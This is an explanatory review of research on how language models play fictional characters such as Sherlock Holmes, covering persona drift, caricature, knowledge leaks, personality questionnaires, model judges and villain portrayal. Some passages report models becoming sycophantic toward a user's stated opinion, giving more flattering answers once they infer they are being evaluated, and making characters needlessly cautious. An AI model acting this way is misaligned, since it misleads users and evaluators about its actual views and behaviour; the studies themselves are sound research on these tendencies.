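Xu and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce persona drift, the gradual loss of the character during a conversation. Using the same small model, they compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on finished dialogues and with reinforcement learning, in which the model holds its own conversations and is rewarded for replies that score well for consistency. In the test, all the models had only the brief profile. The table gives their agreement with the character's profile, out of 100.

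| Training method | After 10 turns | After 60 turns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| Self-distillation | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

In one sample conversation, somebody asks Holmes at turn 15 whether he ever feels lonely. The Holmes produced by ordinary fine-tuning answers that he sometimes does and that it's "natural for anyone to feel that way". At turn 32 he says he wakes early, has breakfast and checks for new cases. At the same turn, the self-distilled Holmes calls routine "the enemy of the observant mind" and says he never misses the personal advertisements in *The Times*.

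One out-of-character reply makes another more likely because the model's input includes the whole conversation so far. Once Holmes has said that loneliness is natural for anyone, the model is continuing a text in which Holmes talks like a counsellor. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only dialogues in which the character has behaved correctly up to that point, so the model isn't trained to recover from a mistake.

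A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Let a be the chance of a slip after a good reply, and b the chance of a return to character after a slip. In the long run,

share of replies out of character = a / (a + b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model playing Holmes slips out of character after 2% of its in-character replies. If it recovers half the time, about 4% of its replies will be out of character. If it recovers only 5% of the time, the share rises to 29%, even though it is no more likely to slip in the first place. Two models that look equally good after a few messages could therefore differ greatly after sixty.

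Xu and colleagues explain their result this way because their student practises on its own conversations of up to 40 turns. When they replaced these conversations with ready-made ones, the benchmark score fell more than when they removed any other part of the method. They didn't test the explanation directly by putting a deliberate mistake into a conversation and measuring what followed.

Some of the self-distilled Holmes's success comes from remembering Doyle's text. When someone asks about tobacco ash at turn 8, he contrasts the dark ash of a Trichinopoly cigar with the white ash of bird's-eye tobacco. The full profile mentions only that he wrote a monograph on ash, but Holmes makes nearly the same comparison in *The Sign of the Four* (1890). The question about loneliness is a better test of personality, and the result is mixed. The self-distilled Holmes doubts that he has emotions "in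 the conventional sense" and admits to a certain restlessness between cases. The answer is clever but rather robotic. Doyle's Holmes can be more direct, as when he asks Watson to stay for the king's visit because "I am lost without my Boswell".

The long-conversation scores also measure only agreement with a profile. Human readers compared the self-distilled model with the one trained by reinforcement learning, but only in five-turn dialogues. They preferred the self-distilled model in 43% of cases and the other in 28%, and the rest were ties.

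A longer prompt is a simpler remedy, and it did better on the benchmark. With the full profile in its prompt and no extra training, the model scored 3.81, compared with 3.51 for the self-distilled model with the brief profile. The model can therefore already do much of what it fails to do with a short prompt, and a user can recover this by writing a longer description. Xu and colleagues tested the brief profile because most users write something short. They don't report whether the full profile also prevents drift over 60 turns.

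### Drift in other models and other conversations

Larger models also drift out of character. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds each. The largest model whose size is public had 49 billion weights. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

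Knowledge, style and consistency all declined in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted help. The characters' measured traits also moved towards those of the same model's default assistant character. The conversations fit well within the models' context windows, so the models could still read the profile. A user who brings Holmes a mystery can probably keep him in character longer than one who asks him to plan a holiday. Few users would see the largest declines, because these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

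When two models talk to each other, one may gradually adopt the other's language and attitudes, a problem researchers call echoing. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied it in conversations between a client and an adviser. They changed only the record of the conversation, labeling every earlier message as either the model's own or its partner's before the model replied. Human checkers then found no echoing, and drift fell for all three models tested. Some drift therefore comes from confusion about who said what, which a developer can fix without training the model.

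To measure drift, Luo and Laban asked the client about its worries, feelings and motives before the conversation and again during it, then compared the embeddings of the answers. This measure counts some good acting as drift, because a client whom Holmes has just reassured should describe her feelings differently.

### Caricature

A model can also keep to a character too rigidly. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of how models simulate people, defines a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates a subject's defining characteristics in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. A Holmes who is rude to everyone is a caricature because his rudeness is exaggerated and readers recognise him by it. Television fans call the gradual form of this Flanderization, after Ned Flanders in *The Simpsons*, who began as a friendly, churchgoing neighbour and over the years became a dogmatic Bible-thumper.

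The best-known line of the caricature Holmes is "Elementary, my dear Watson", which he never says in Doyle's stories. He says "elementary" and "my dear Watson" separately, and other people put the two together. A model trained on a century of parodies may well attribute the phrase to him.

Early research on role-play encouraged catchphrases. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) wanted to get beyond general roles such as "programmer" and gave Sherlock Holmes as their example of a specific character. They assembled 168,093 sample answers for 100 characters, mostly from films and television, and trained small models on them. One of their two style requirements was that characters use their catchphrases, which they had GPT-4 list for each character.

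About 88% of the samples were everyday tasks done in character. In one, Hannibal Lecter counts the items in a list of fruit, answers "Three, my dear", and calls the list a charming little selection. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers for these tasks, and one of the main scores measured how many words a new answer shared with them in the same order, so a high score meant writing like GPT-4's version of Lecter. Wang and colleagues also used human judges, but a model trained on this material would still learn to play Lecter by adding a flourish to any answer.

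More capable models exaggerate traits as well as phrases. In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 18 models play ordinary people in scenes with other characters, using profiles derived from blogs. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, but it did badly with Caleb Black, a bank clerk who can't decide between two phones. His profile describes him as hesitant, rational, impulsive and concerned about other people's opinions. GPT-5.1 turned nearly all of his hesitation into worry about his image, such as which phone "looks better on me" at work, and largely ignored whether either phone was any good.

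In one role, models play Henry Long, a thoughtful supermarket owner who values his time and has to choose a set of tyres. GPT-5.1's Henry chooses quickly, then repeatedly demands to know when his car will be ready, blocks another customer's way, and flattens a warranty sheet on the counter as if marking his territory. Qwen3-32B's Henry takes the same leather-bound notebook from his pocket five times in three rounds. Shi and colleagues conclude that models find ordinary indecision harder to play than dramatic or highly stylised roles.

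Two cases chosen for their low scores can't establish that, and the instructions may have caused some of the exaggeration. They required each action to "significantly advance the story" and each line of dialogue to contain a new fact or question. A man who is quietly thinking about tyres can't do either. If the instructions are part of the cause, Holmes should be easier to imitate, since he is already dramatic. But a model could still exaggerate him in the same way in scenes where he says little or lets a client talk.

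A model that exaggerates a character's speech can also make the character act timidly. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models replay 40 stories. At 3,846 points where a character makes a choice, they compared the character's action with what the model did without the character's profile. Interviews within the story confirmed that the models could still identify the characters they were playing. But where the model's own tendency differed from the character's, the model's was more cautious, and the replayed stories were flatter and cooler than the originals.

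In "Charles Augustus Milverton", Holmes burgles a blackmailer's house. A model with this tendency might write perfect Victorian English but have Holmes send a firm letter to Scotland Yard instead of breaking in.

### What Holmes cannot know yet

A character's knowledge depends on the point he has reached in the story, but the full profile of Holmes combines details from several points, so a model that follows all of it plays several versions of him at once. The profile makes him about 35, but he has already survived the Reichenbach Falls and spent three years in hiding. A later story makes him about 60 in 1914, so he would have been about 40 when he returned to London in 1894. The profile also includes his ignorance of astronomy, which dates from his first weeks with Watson. By the time of "The Greek Interpreter", the two are chatting about slow changes in the tilt of the earth's axis.

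*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter*. Each character is placed at a particular moment in the story. Some questions concern the future, such as asking Harry in his first year at school who his wife is. Others concern events that the character missed. Hermione didn't see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas that year, but Ron did, so the two should give different answers. A third group contains false assumptions, which the character should correct. Ahn and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, then among the best models, often gave characters knowledge they shouldn't have had.

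A catchphrase can cause the same error. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a model that narrated *Raiders of the Lost Ark* as an interactive story. The plan was to reveal Indiana Jones's fear of snakes in the Well of Souls, late in the film. The model had him say his famous line about snakes in the opening temple, about an hour too early, though the words were exactly right for the character.

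*Living the Novel* (2025) reports that a model trained on a character's voice sounded authentic but confidently made up events and relationships. The usual remedy is to let the model look up passages in the book, but a search by similarity of meaning also finds passages from chapters the character hasn't reached yet. *Staying In Character* (2026) restricts the search to what the character has learned by that point in the story, and tests the result with 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. For 1,944 of the questions, the right answer is that the character cannot know.

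A model may recognise a limit on what its character knows and still go beyond it. *CHARM* (2026) tests the two abilities, recognising the limit and keeping to it, with separate questions. It asks whether the character has heard of something, then asks for a fact about it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measured the gap in 480 scenes that give the model information its character can't have. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who speaks no Spanish, what they said.

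To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang gave each scene a twin with a different object and place:

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share with the twin's fact

Net use is the percentage of replies that mention the mirror or the warehouse minus the percentage that mention the twin's object or place, so 75% and 8% give 67 points. Across 11 open-weight models, net use averaged 67 points when the character couldn't understand the language and 72 points when he couldn't hear the speech. Most of these models answered correctly when asked whether the character could understand the language. In one reply, the character says he can't understand the speech but still reveals part of it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

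The leading commercial models of 2026 did much better. Five of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had a net use of 9 points or less. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a net use of 26 points for a foreign language, which fell to 3 when it reasoned more before answering. But a model that did well with one format could still do badly with another. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, and a combination of such changes took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

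Zhang found that giving the model only what the character can observe is a reliable solution. A developer could do this for a new mystery by keeping the culprit's name out of the prompt until Holmes has worked it out. This wouldn't help with the old mysteries. If a user plays Helen Stoner from "The Speckled Band" and describes a whistle in the night, the developer can leave the snake out of the prompt, but the model was trained on the story and may still reveal it.

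## Fictional characters given personality tests

A judge who compares Holmes with a profile can easily see that he shouldn't have explained the eclipse, but it is harder to tell whether he has the right personality. Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires, and *InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used these on models playing 32 well-known characters, including Hermione Granger, James Bond and Sheldon Cooper from *The Big Bang Theory*, then compared the results with the personalities that fans see in the characters. The characters ran on GPT-3.5, so these are early results for role-play.

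The main questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The researchers also used twelve specialised questionnaires and 16Personalities, a popular online test that places people on four scales, such as introvert to extravert.

### An interview instead of a form

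Earlier researchers had asked the model to fill in the Big Five Inventory in character, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When playing Zhong Li, a cultured and rather solemn figure from the video game *Genshin Impact*, the model gave a 1 to the statement "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences".

Wang and colleagues turned the statement into a question and asked Zhong Li in a new conversation, "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?" He replied that art is everywhere in his homeland and lets people feel deeper emotions. A second model, the interviewer, read this answer and converted it to a 5. His average score across all the openness statements rose from 2.3 on the form to 3.7 in the interview. In another version, which usually worked better, the interviewer read several answers together and scored the trait directly, giving Zhong Li a 3.9.

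Filling in the questionnaire conflicts with the instruction to stay in character, and some models refused because they were playing uncooperative people. The researchers had to count those refusals as neutral answers. A number also shows little of how the character thinks, so the underlying model's own habits can easily determine it. Asking the character to explain his reasons before choosing a number helped only slightly.

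The interview depends on the interviewer's judgement, so Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's trait scores with human ones in 100 cases. The scores differed by less than a point in 82 cases and by more than a point in only four. The researchers also hid the characters' names from the interviewer, because its scores might otherwise have reflected what fans say about characters such as Hermione.

### How well the traits matched

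The researchers took the correct answers from a website where fans vote on characters' personalities. For example, they labeled a character extraverted if more than 60% of voters said so, and introverted if fewer than 40% did. They left out traits on which the fans were more evenly divided. A model was right about a trait if its score fell on the same side of the midpoint as the label.

| Method | Big Five, each trait | Big Five, whole profile | 16Personalities, each scale | 16Personalities, whole profile |
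|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 63% | 7% | 66% | 22% |
| Interview | 77% | 31% | 81% | 45% |

The 81% is the study's headline result, and the 31% looks much worse, but the two are compatible. If a model gets each trait right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

chance of getting all five right = p⁵

With 77% accuracy on each trait, and assuming the traits are independent, all five would be right about 27% of the time, which is close to the observed 31%. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

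Accuracy varied widely between traits. With GPT-3.5 as the interviewer, the characters matched their labels 94% of the time on agreeableness and about 75% on openness and conscientiousness, but only 59% on extraversion and 57% on neuroticism, which is not much better than chance. The models could evidently distinguish pleasant characters from unpleasant ones, but often got wrong how sociable or anxious they were.

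The prompts revealed some of the answers. Hermione's described her as "smart, diligent, and confident", which largely answers a question about whether she does a thorough job. But when the researchers removed the descriptions and left only sample dialogue and experiences, accuracy on the Big Five was 71%, the same as with the descriptions alone. The model could therefore infer traits without a list of them, although it had probably also learned about these characters in training.

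Characters on character.ai, a commercial role-play service, scored much lower, at 52%. They agreed with 66% of the questions and disagreed with only 17%. When asked whether he tends to worry that things will get worse, character.ai's Zhong Li said he often does. The GPT-3.5 version said worrying solves nothing, which suits him better.

A model from 2023 could usually describe a character's personality correctly when asked the right questions. This counts against the claim that models can't imitate personality, at least in this coarse sense. The test doesn't distinguish a slightly arrogant Holmes from an insufferable one, because both score on the same side of the midpoint.

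### Knowledge, style and personality compared

*InCharacter* scores personality but not style or knowledge, so it can't show which of the three is hardest to imitate. Some other benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) score them separately. CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, has separate scores for a character's knowledge, utterances and behaviour, according to *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026). But *PsyPlay* (2025) notes that CharacterEval's personality test has the model assess itself. Wang and colleagues found that method unreliable.

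*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two other benchmarks: CharacterBench, which scores replies from 1 to 5, and SocialBench, which consists largely of multiple-choice questions. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fourth, RPEval. Online volunteers answered yes-or-no questions about what a character would decide in a given situation, and RPEval includes only the questions on which more than 70% agreed. The table shows the model with the best average on each benchmark.

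| Benchmark and best model | Knowledge | Style | Personality or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBench: Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Facts 2.4, limits of knowledge 4.4 | – | Attributes 4.5 and 4.4, behaviour 3.9 and 3.8 |
| SocialBench: Character-R1, 7 billion weights (2026) | 90% | 80% | Social preferences 82–92% |
| RPEval: Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Limits of knowledge 60% | – | Decisions 74% |

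Personality is not the lowest score on any of the three benchmarks. On CharacterBench, the lowest score is for factual accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.9 on facts, higher than Claude, but this was still Gemini's lowest score. On SocialBench, style scored below both knowledge and social preferences, and on RPEval, decisions scored highest. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that personality scored above style and knowledge for Holmes and 49 other characters when the model had a full profile.

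One difference on CharacterBench supports the idea that part of personality is hard to imitate. Claude scored about 4.4 for keeping a character's attributes consistent and 3.8 for keeping its behaviour consistent. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar gap. Both models seem better at keeping track of what a character is like than at behaving accordingly.

A reply can also match a character's style while showing knowledge the character couldn't have. El Boudouri and colleagues had GPT-4o play Ilya Petrov, a Russian monk living in 1125, and asked him who directed the film *Inception*. He began "Ah, my dear brother" and said the matter was far beyond his time, but still named Christopher Nolan. GPT-4o stayed within its characters' knowledge in only 6% of such scenarios, though it chose the expected decision 71% of the time.

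### Why the scores are hard to compare

Facts may have scored lower than behaviour (2.4 against 3.8) because of how they were tested, not because behaviour is easier. *CharacterBench* (2024) describes testing some aspects of a character with questions about one specific thing, such as a detail from the character's past, and others with questions that leave the character free to respond. A wrong date is easy to mark as wrong, but many replies could fit a proud or timid character. Every model that Tang and colleagues tested, from small open-weight models to Claude, scored lowest on facts, which suggests that the fact questions are harder or more strictly marked.

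The RPEval scores differ in how much guessing helps. A decision has two possible answers, so guessing should be right about half the time. In another part of the benchmark, the model names the character's emotion from a list of 13, and guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 74% for decisions and 53% for emotions. To allow for guessing, we can measure how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score the model covered:

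adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For decisions this is (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.48, and for emotions it is (0.53 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 0.49, so the apparent 21-point lead for decisions disappears. El Boudouri and colleagues did not test style or personality traits because they thought a single reply was too short to show them.

SocialBench is limited in a different way, because picking the reply that sounds like Holmes from a list is easier than writing one. Similarly, the models that could recognise an author's writing often couldn't imitate it.

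Comparing models on one aspect is safer than comparing aspects for one model. On CharacterBench, GPT-3.5 came within 0.25 points of Claude Opus 4 on all four measures of attributes and behaviour. Either models improved little at playing characters between the two, or the benchmark is poor at detecting the improvement.

The Character-R1 method trains a model to name, before replying, the aspect of the character that matters most at that moment, such as knowledge, style or worldview. The model earns one reward for naming the right aspect and another for wording its reply like a reference answer. For a model with 7 billion weights, the training raised the memory score by 0.5 points and the facts score by 0.3, but the two behaviour scores by only about 0.1 each. Naming the aspect first seems to help the model more with recalling details about the character than with behaving like the character.

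### Saying and doing

*ArcANE* (2026) classes *InCharacter* as a test of traits that doesn't examine behaviour within a story. A model could do well on such a test and still write dull scenes. Suppose an interviewer asks Holmes whether he finds fault with others. The model can turn the word "arrogant" in his profile into a rude answer. But when a client reports that his brother is missing, no question prompts the model to show this arrogance, and Holmes may offer to examine the facts together, one step at a time.

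Wang and colleagues' results depended heavily on the questions they asked. When they replaced the interview questions with everyday instructions such as "Generate a disclaimer with ten words" and had GPT-4 infer the characters' traits from the replies, accuracy on the Big Five fell from 77% to 60%. The share of characters with the whole profile right fell from about 31% to 6%. This is partly because a ten-word reply leaves little room to show a trait like neuroticism. But many users ask their characters for this kind of help, and they would see little of the personality that the interview brought out.

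In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) directly tested the gap between stated traits and behaviour. They gave 12 chat models an agreeable persona made up of trait words, then measured the models' agreeableness on the Big Five questionnaire and their sycophancy. They tested sycophancy by having each model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the same dilemma with a user's opposite opinion to see whether it changed its answer to agree.

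The researchers asked how well each measure revealed whether the persona was in use. They reported a coefficient, β, with this meaning:

odds after a rise of one standard deviation = odds before × e^β

With one wording of the agreeable persona, the model described itself as far more agreeable but was hardly more sycophantic. A rise of one standard deviation in agreeableness on the questionnaire multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52 (β = 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (β = 0.03). Other wordings had somewhat larger effects on sycophancy, but nothing close to those on the questionnaire. A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on how many risks the model took in a card game.

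Sycophancy is only one possible sign of agreeableness, since agreeable people don't always abandon their moral views when someone disagrees. A general trait score also misses the if-then patterns that Mischel and Shoda described. Han and colleagues tested personas made from lists of adjectives, not fictional characters with a history and motives, and they didn't test reasoning models. They also compared the models' stated traits with their behaviour when no special persona was in use. Most models did no better than chance at matching the relationships between traits and behaviour known from people, but one of the larger ones, Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, matched them 82% of the time. The gap between stated traits and behaviour may therefore be smaller in newer models.

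*ANIMASK* showed a similar gap, since its models knew which fictional characters they were playing but made them overcautious. Together, the two studies suggest that a questionnaire mainly measures a model's knowledge of a character's personality. A model needs that knowledge to play the character well, but it isn't enough.

### Answers that make a good impression

Job applicants tend to describe themselves as more organised and less anxious than they are. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, and language models do it too. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites experiments in which several families of models gave answers closer to the desirable end of the Big Five traits once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models avoided expressing less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly,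 but expressed them when asked indirectly.

The same review describes a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models exaggerated their extraversion and understated their neuroticism. The characters in *InCharacter* got these two traits wrong most often. A bias towards cheerful, calm answers might explain this, but Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether the errors went in that direction. The bias also can't fully explain the pattern, because agreeableness is just as desirable and the characters matched it best.

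Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how easily a model playing a part can improve its answers. They gave nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 50 invented personas. Each persona answered a Big Five questionnaire twice, once honestly and once trying to make the best possible impression. The researchers then calculated an effect size for each trait:

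d = average shift between the two answers / standard deviation of the shifts

If three personas' scores for conscientiousness rose by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the average shift would be 1 and the standard deviation would be 0.5, so d, the average shift divided by the standard deviation, would be 2. On the ordinary form, all nine models' scores moved significantly towards the desirable end on all five traits.

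As a remedy, the researchers offered statements in pairs and asked which one fits better. For example, a persona might have to choose between being imaginative and keeping promises. Since both sound equally good, agreeing with everything can't make the model look better. With 30 such pairs, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired form was somewhat worse at recovering the assigned personality, so it is most useful when the situation favors answers that look good.

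Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression, so their experiment shows that models can make a character's answers more flattering when told to, but not how often they do so otherwise. For fictional characters, a questionnaire with paired choices would at least prevent a model answering as Holmes from claiming every virtue.

Even accurate answers may be too consistent. *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* had GPT-4 play real people whose Big Five scores were known. Its questionnaire answers matched theirs closely but were more consistent with one another than the people's own answers. The match became less reliable as the roles grew more complex. A real person may be punctual at work but forget birthdays, and a model that has learned only that they are conscientious will probably portray them as remembering birthdays too.

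### Whether model judges know who is speaking

Models assign many of these scores, so it matters whether a model judge can recognise a character at all. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short exchanges written by people. The judge sees a line from a named character and a reply from an unnamed one, then chooses the second speaker from four or five candidates with similar profiles. Most of the 28,565 exchanges come from English novels, and the rest come from Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to people of different ages.

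The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right speaker 69% of the time. GPT-4o scored 41% and GPT-3.5 scored 33%, not far above guessing. Twenty university students averaged 91%.

The 69% and 91% scores can't be compared fairly because the models and the students answered different questions. The researchers had removed exchanges that were easy for another model, Qwen-max. The students answered only 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Choosing questions that a model got wrong makes people look better by comparison, but it is still striking that the students found nearly all of them easy. Some of the questions are also flawed. One lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates. Gemini ranked the right speaker first or second 93% of the time.

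A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified a speaker in an exchange from *Harry Potter*. Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and the other speaker answers that Harry is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. The reply is obviously Ron's, but the model gave Hermione a probability of 75% and Ron 10%, because the reply seemed too measured for him.

A judge that reasons this way would mark down the real Ron for being calm. It would probably score an imitation higher if it lost its temper in every scene. Training a model to score well with such a judge could therefore produce a caricature, like a Holmes based on his reputation instead of his personality.

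This weakens some results more than others. RPEval compares each decision with an answer chosen by people, so it needs no judge. The interviewer in *InCharacter* rated traits from answers to direct questions, a much easier job, and its ratings agreed well with human ones. CharacterBench uses a judge trained on human scores, and that judge agreed with people better than general-purpose models did. Xu and colleagues' scores for Holmes are less certain, because GPT-5.1 judged how well his replies fitted each part of his character. GPT-5.1 is newer than any model in Zhou and colleagues' test and may be a better judge. In that test, models trained to reason did much better than others, while extra training on role-play material made two models worse at recognising who was speaking.

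## Villains and egoists: characters whose traits conflict with training

*InCharacter* found that a model interviewed in character usually gets the character's agreeableness right, so it can tell a pleasant character from a nasty one. Playing the nasty one through a whole scene may be harder, because developers train chat models to be helpful and honest and to avoid causing harm, while a villain lies, schemes and hurts people. If post-training interferes with role-play, it should interfere most with playing villains.

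Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from CoSER, a public collection of scenes from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels. Moral paragons are virtuous and unselfish, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have personal faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains set out to hurt people, like Joffrey, the sadistic boy king in George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Villains made up only 2.6% of the collection, so the researchers took 200 characters from each level to balance the test.

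Leading models from 2025 each received a character profile, a list of traits and a scene description, and then had to continue the story. The prompt described the model as an expert actor to make clear that the villainy was a performance and to reduce refusals.

### Scheming replaced by shouting

One of the scenes comes from Sarah J. Maas's fantasy novels. Maeve, an ancient queen and skilled manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the book she tries to seduce him, using magic to take the shapes of two other women, but he refuses her because she is his brother's wife.

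Claude Opus 4.1 turned this scene into a shouting match. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces. The model judge took 5 points from Maeve for giving away the location of a key too easily and 3 for snarling and losing her temper. It took 4 points from Erawan for revealing family history and another 4 for physical aggression.

An earlier version of the paper by Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also describes how GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, played the scene. Its Maeve smiles, hints at a "memory of home" and probes for weaknesses, while Erawan stays amused and gives little away. Each character lost 4 points.

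Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression, so a model playing a schemer makes her angry instead. The key indicates another possible influence, since Maeve's most damaging mistake was to volunteer useful information, as assistants routinely do.

The judge may have misread the scene. It marked GLM's Maeve down for impersonating Erawan's brother, as reckless and slightly out of character, but Maas's Maeve impersonates two people in the same scene. Scoring the novels' own dialogue the same way would help show how many of the deductions come from the judge.

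### How the score works

The judge gives each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character is then

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a character who talks more has more chances to go wrong.

Suppose Maeve speaks six times in both versions. Claude's Maeve has deductions of 5 and 3, so D is 8 and Dₘ is 5. Her score is 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. GLM's Maeve has a single deduction of 4, so her score is 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

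The table shows the average scores of six of the 18 models. The 18 include some models twice, with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 2.63 | 2.41 |
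| Qwen3-Max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 |
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |

The average score falls at every step, but mostly between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. It falls only another 0.09 from egoists to villains, and GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max scored at least as well on villains as on egoists. The models therefore seem to have trouble with selfishness, and outright malice adds little to the difficulty.

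Scores fall by 0.59 in total from paragons to villains. The formula subtracts 0.5 for each extra point of deduction, or 0.6 if that point also makes the worst fault worse. If villains and paragons speak equally often, the average portrayal of a villain is therefore about one point of severity worse than that of a paragon. The difference is consistent but modest, and even the paragons lose a good deal.

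Changing the prompt from "you are" the character to "you are playing" the character made almost no difference. Letting the models reason before answering had almost no effect either, moving the average for villains from 2.59 to 2.57.

Yi and colleagues also argue that scores drop more for models with strong safety training, and give Claude as their example. The evidence is weak. Scores for the four Claude entries fell by 0.64 to 0.81 between paragons and villains, more than the average, but DeepSeek V3's score fell by 0.85. The researchers also had no independent measure of how much safety training each model had received.

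They also found that a model's rank on the Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, poorly predicted how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 ranked first for villains but tenth on the Arena. But all the models tested had similar scores near the top of the Arena, so a strong relationship would have been hard to detect.

### Which traits cost most

In the earlier version, Yi and colleagues broke down the penalties by 77 traits, such as "brave" and "manipulative". The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the penalty was 3.55 for hypocritical characters, 3.54 for deceitful ones and 3.52 for selfish ones, but only 3.33 for cruel ones. This fits the scene in the tower, where the model produced open hostility more easily than deceit.

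Other results fit the explanation less well. The highest penalty for any of the common traits was 3.74, for loyal villains. Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, higher than that for cruel villains, yet no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Loyalty may be hard to portray because it depends on what one character owes another, which a model can't show through tone of voice.

These penalties also can't isolate the effect of a single trait, because each penalty covers the whole performance and the average character has about six traits. A deceitful villain, for example, is usually cruel and ambitious as well. The penalty for ambition was 3.03 in flawed-but-good characters and 3.51 in villains, whose other traits are usually worse.

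The labels explain little about which villains are hard to imitate, and aggressive characters are not consistently easy. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive pub brawler in *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest, with a penalty of 1.29. John Beecham, the murderer in *The Alienist*, is also labelled violent and cruel, but he was the hardest of all, with a penalty of 3.88.

Kate in John Steinbeck's *East of Eden* and Lilith in Cassandra Clare's *City of Glass* share four of their five listed traits: malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative. Kate's fifth trait is cold, and Lilith's is wise. Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89. The difference could come from the scene, from how much each character had to say, or from something about Kate that the five traits leave out.

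The judge also scores the performance against these labels, so a performance might lose points for showing Joffrey briefly frightened when a starving crowd surrounds him.

### Fame, format and morality compared

Besides differing in morality, villains may be less famous than heroes or have thinner profiles. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences using 211 character profiles. Of these, 109 describe characters from well-known films, series and games, including three from *Sherlock Holmes*, and 102 describe characters invented for the study. To make the two groups comparable, the researchers had a model write stories about the invented characters, then summarized those stories in the same way as the fan pages about the famous ones.

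Every profile has the same 28 fields, on topics such as appearance, personality, relationships, goals and skills. The design draws partly on Mischel and Shoda's theory. A second version of each profile gives the same information in continuous prose. GPT-4o rated the morality of each profile from 1 to 10. The researchers counted 5 or less as immoral, which gave 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. In a sample of 40, the majority judgment of three people matched this classification 90% of the time.

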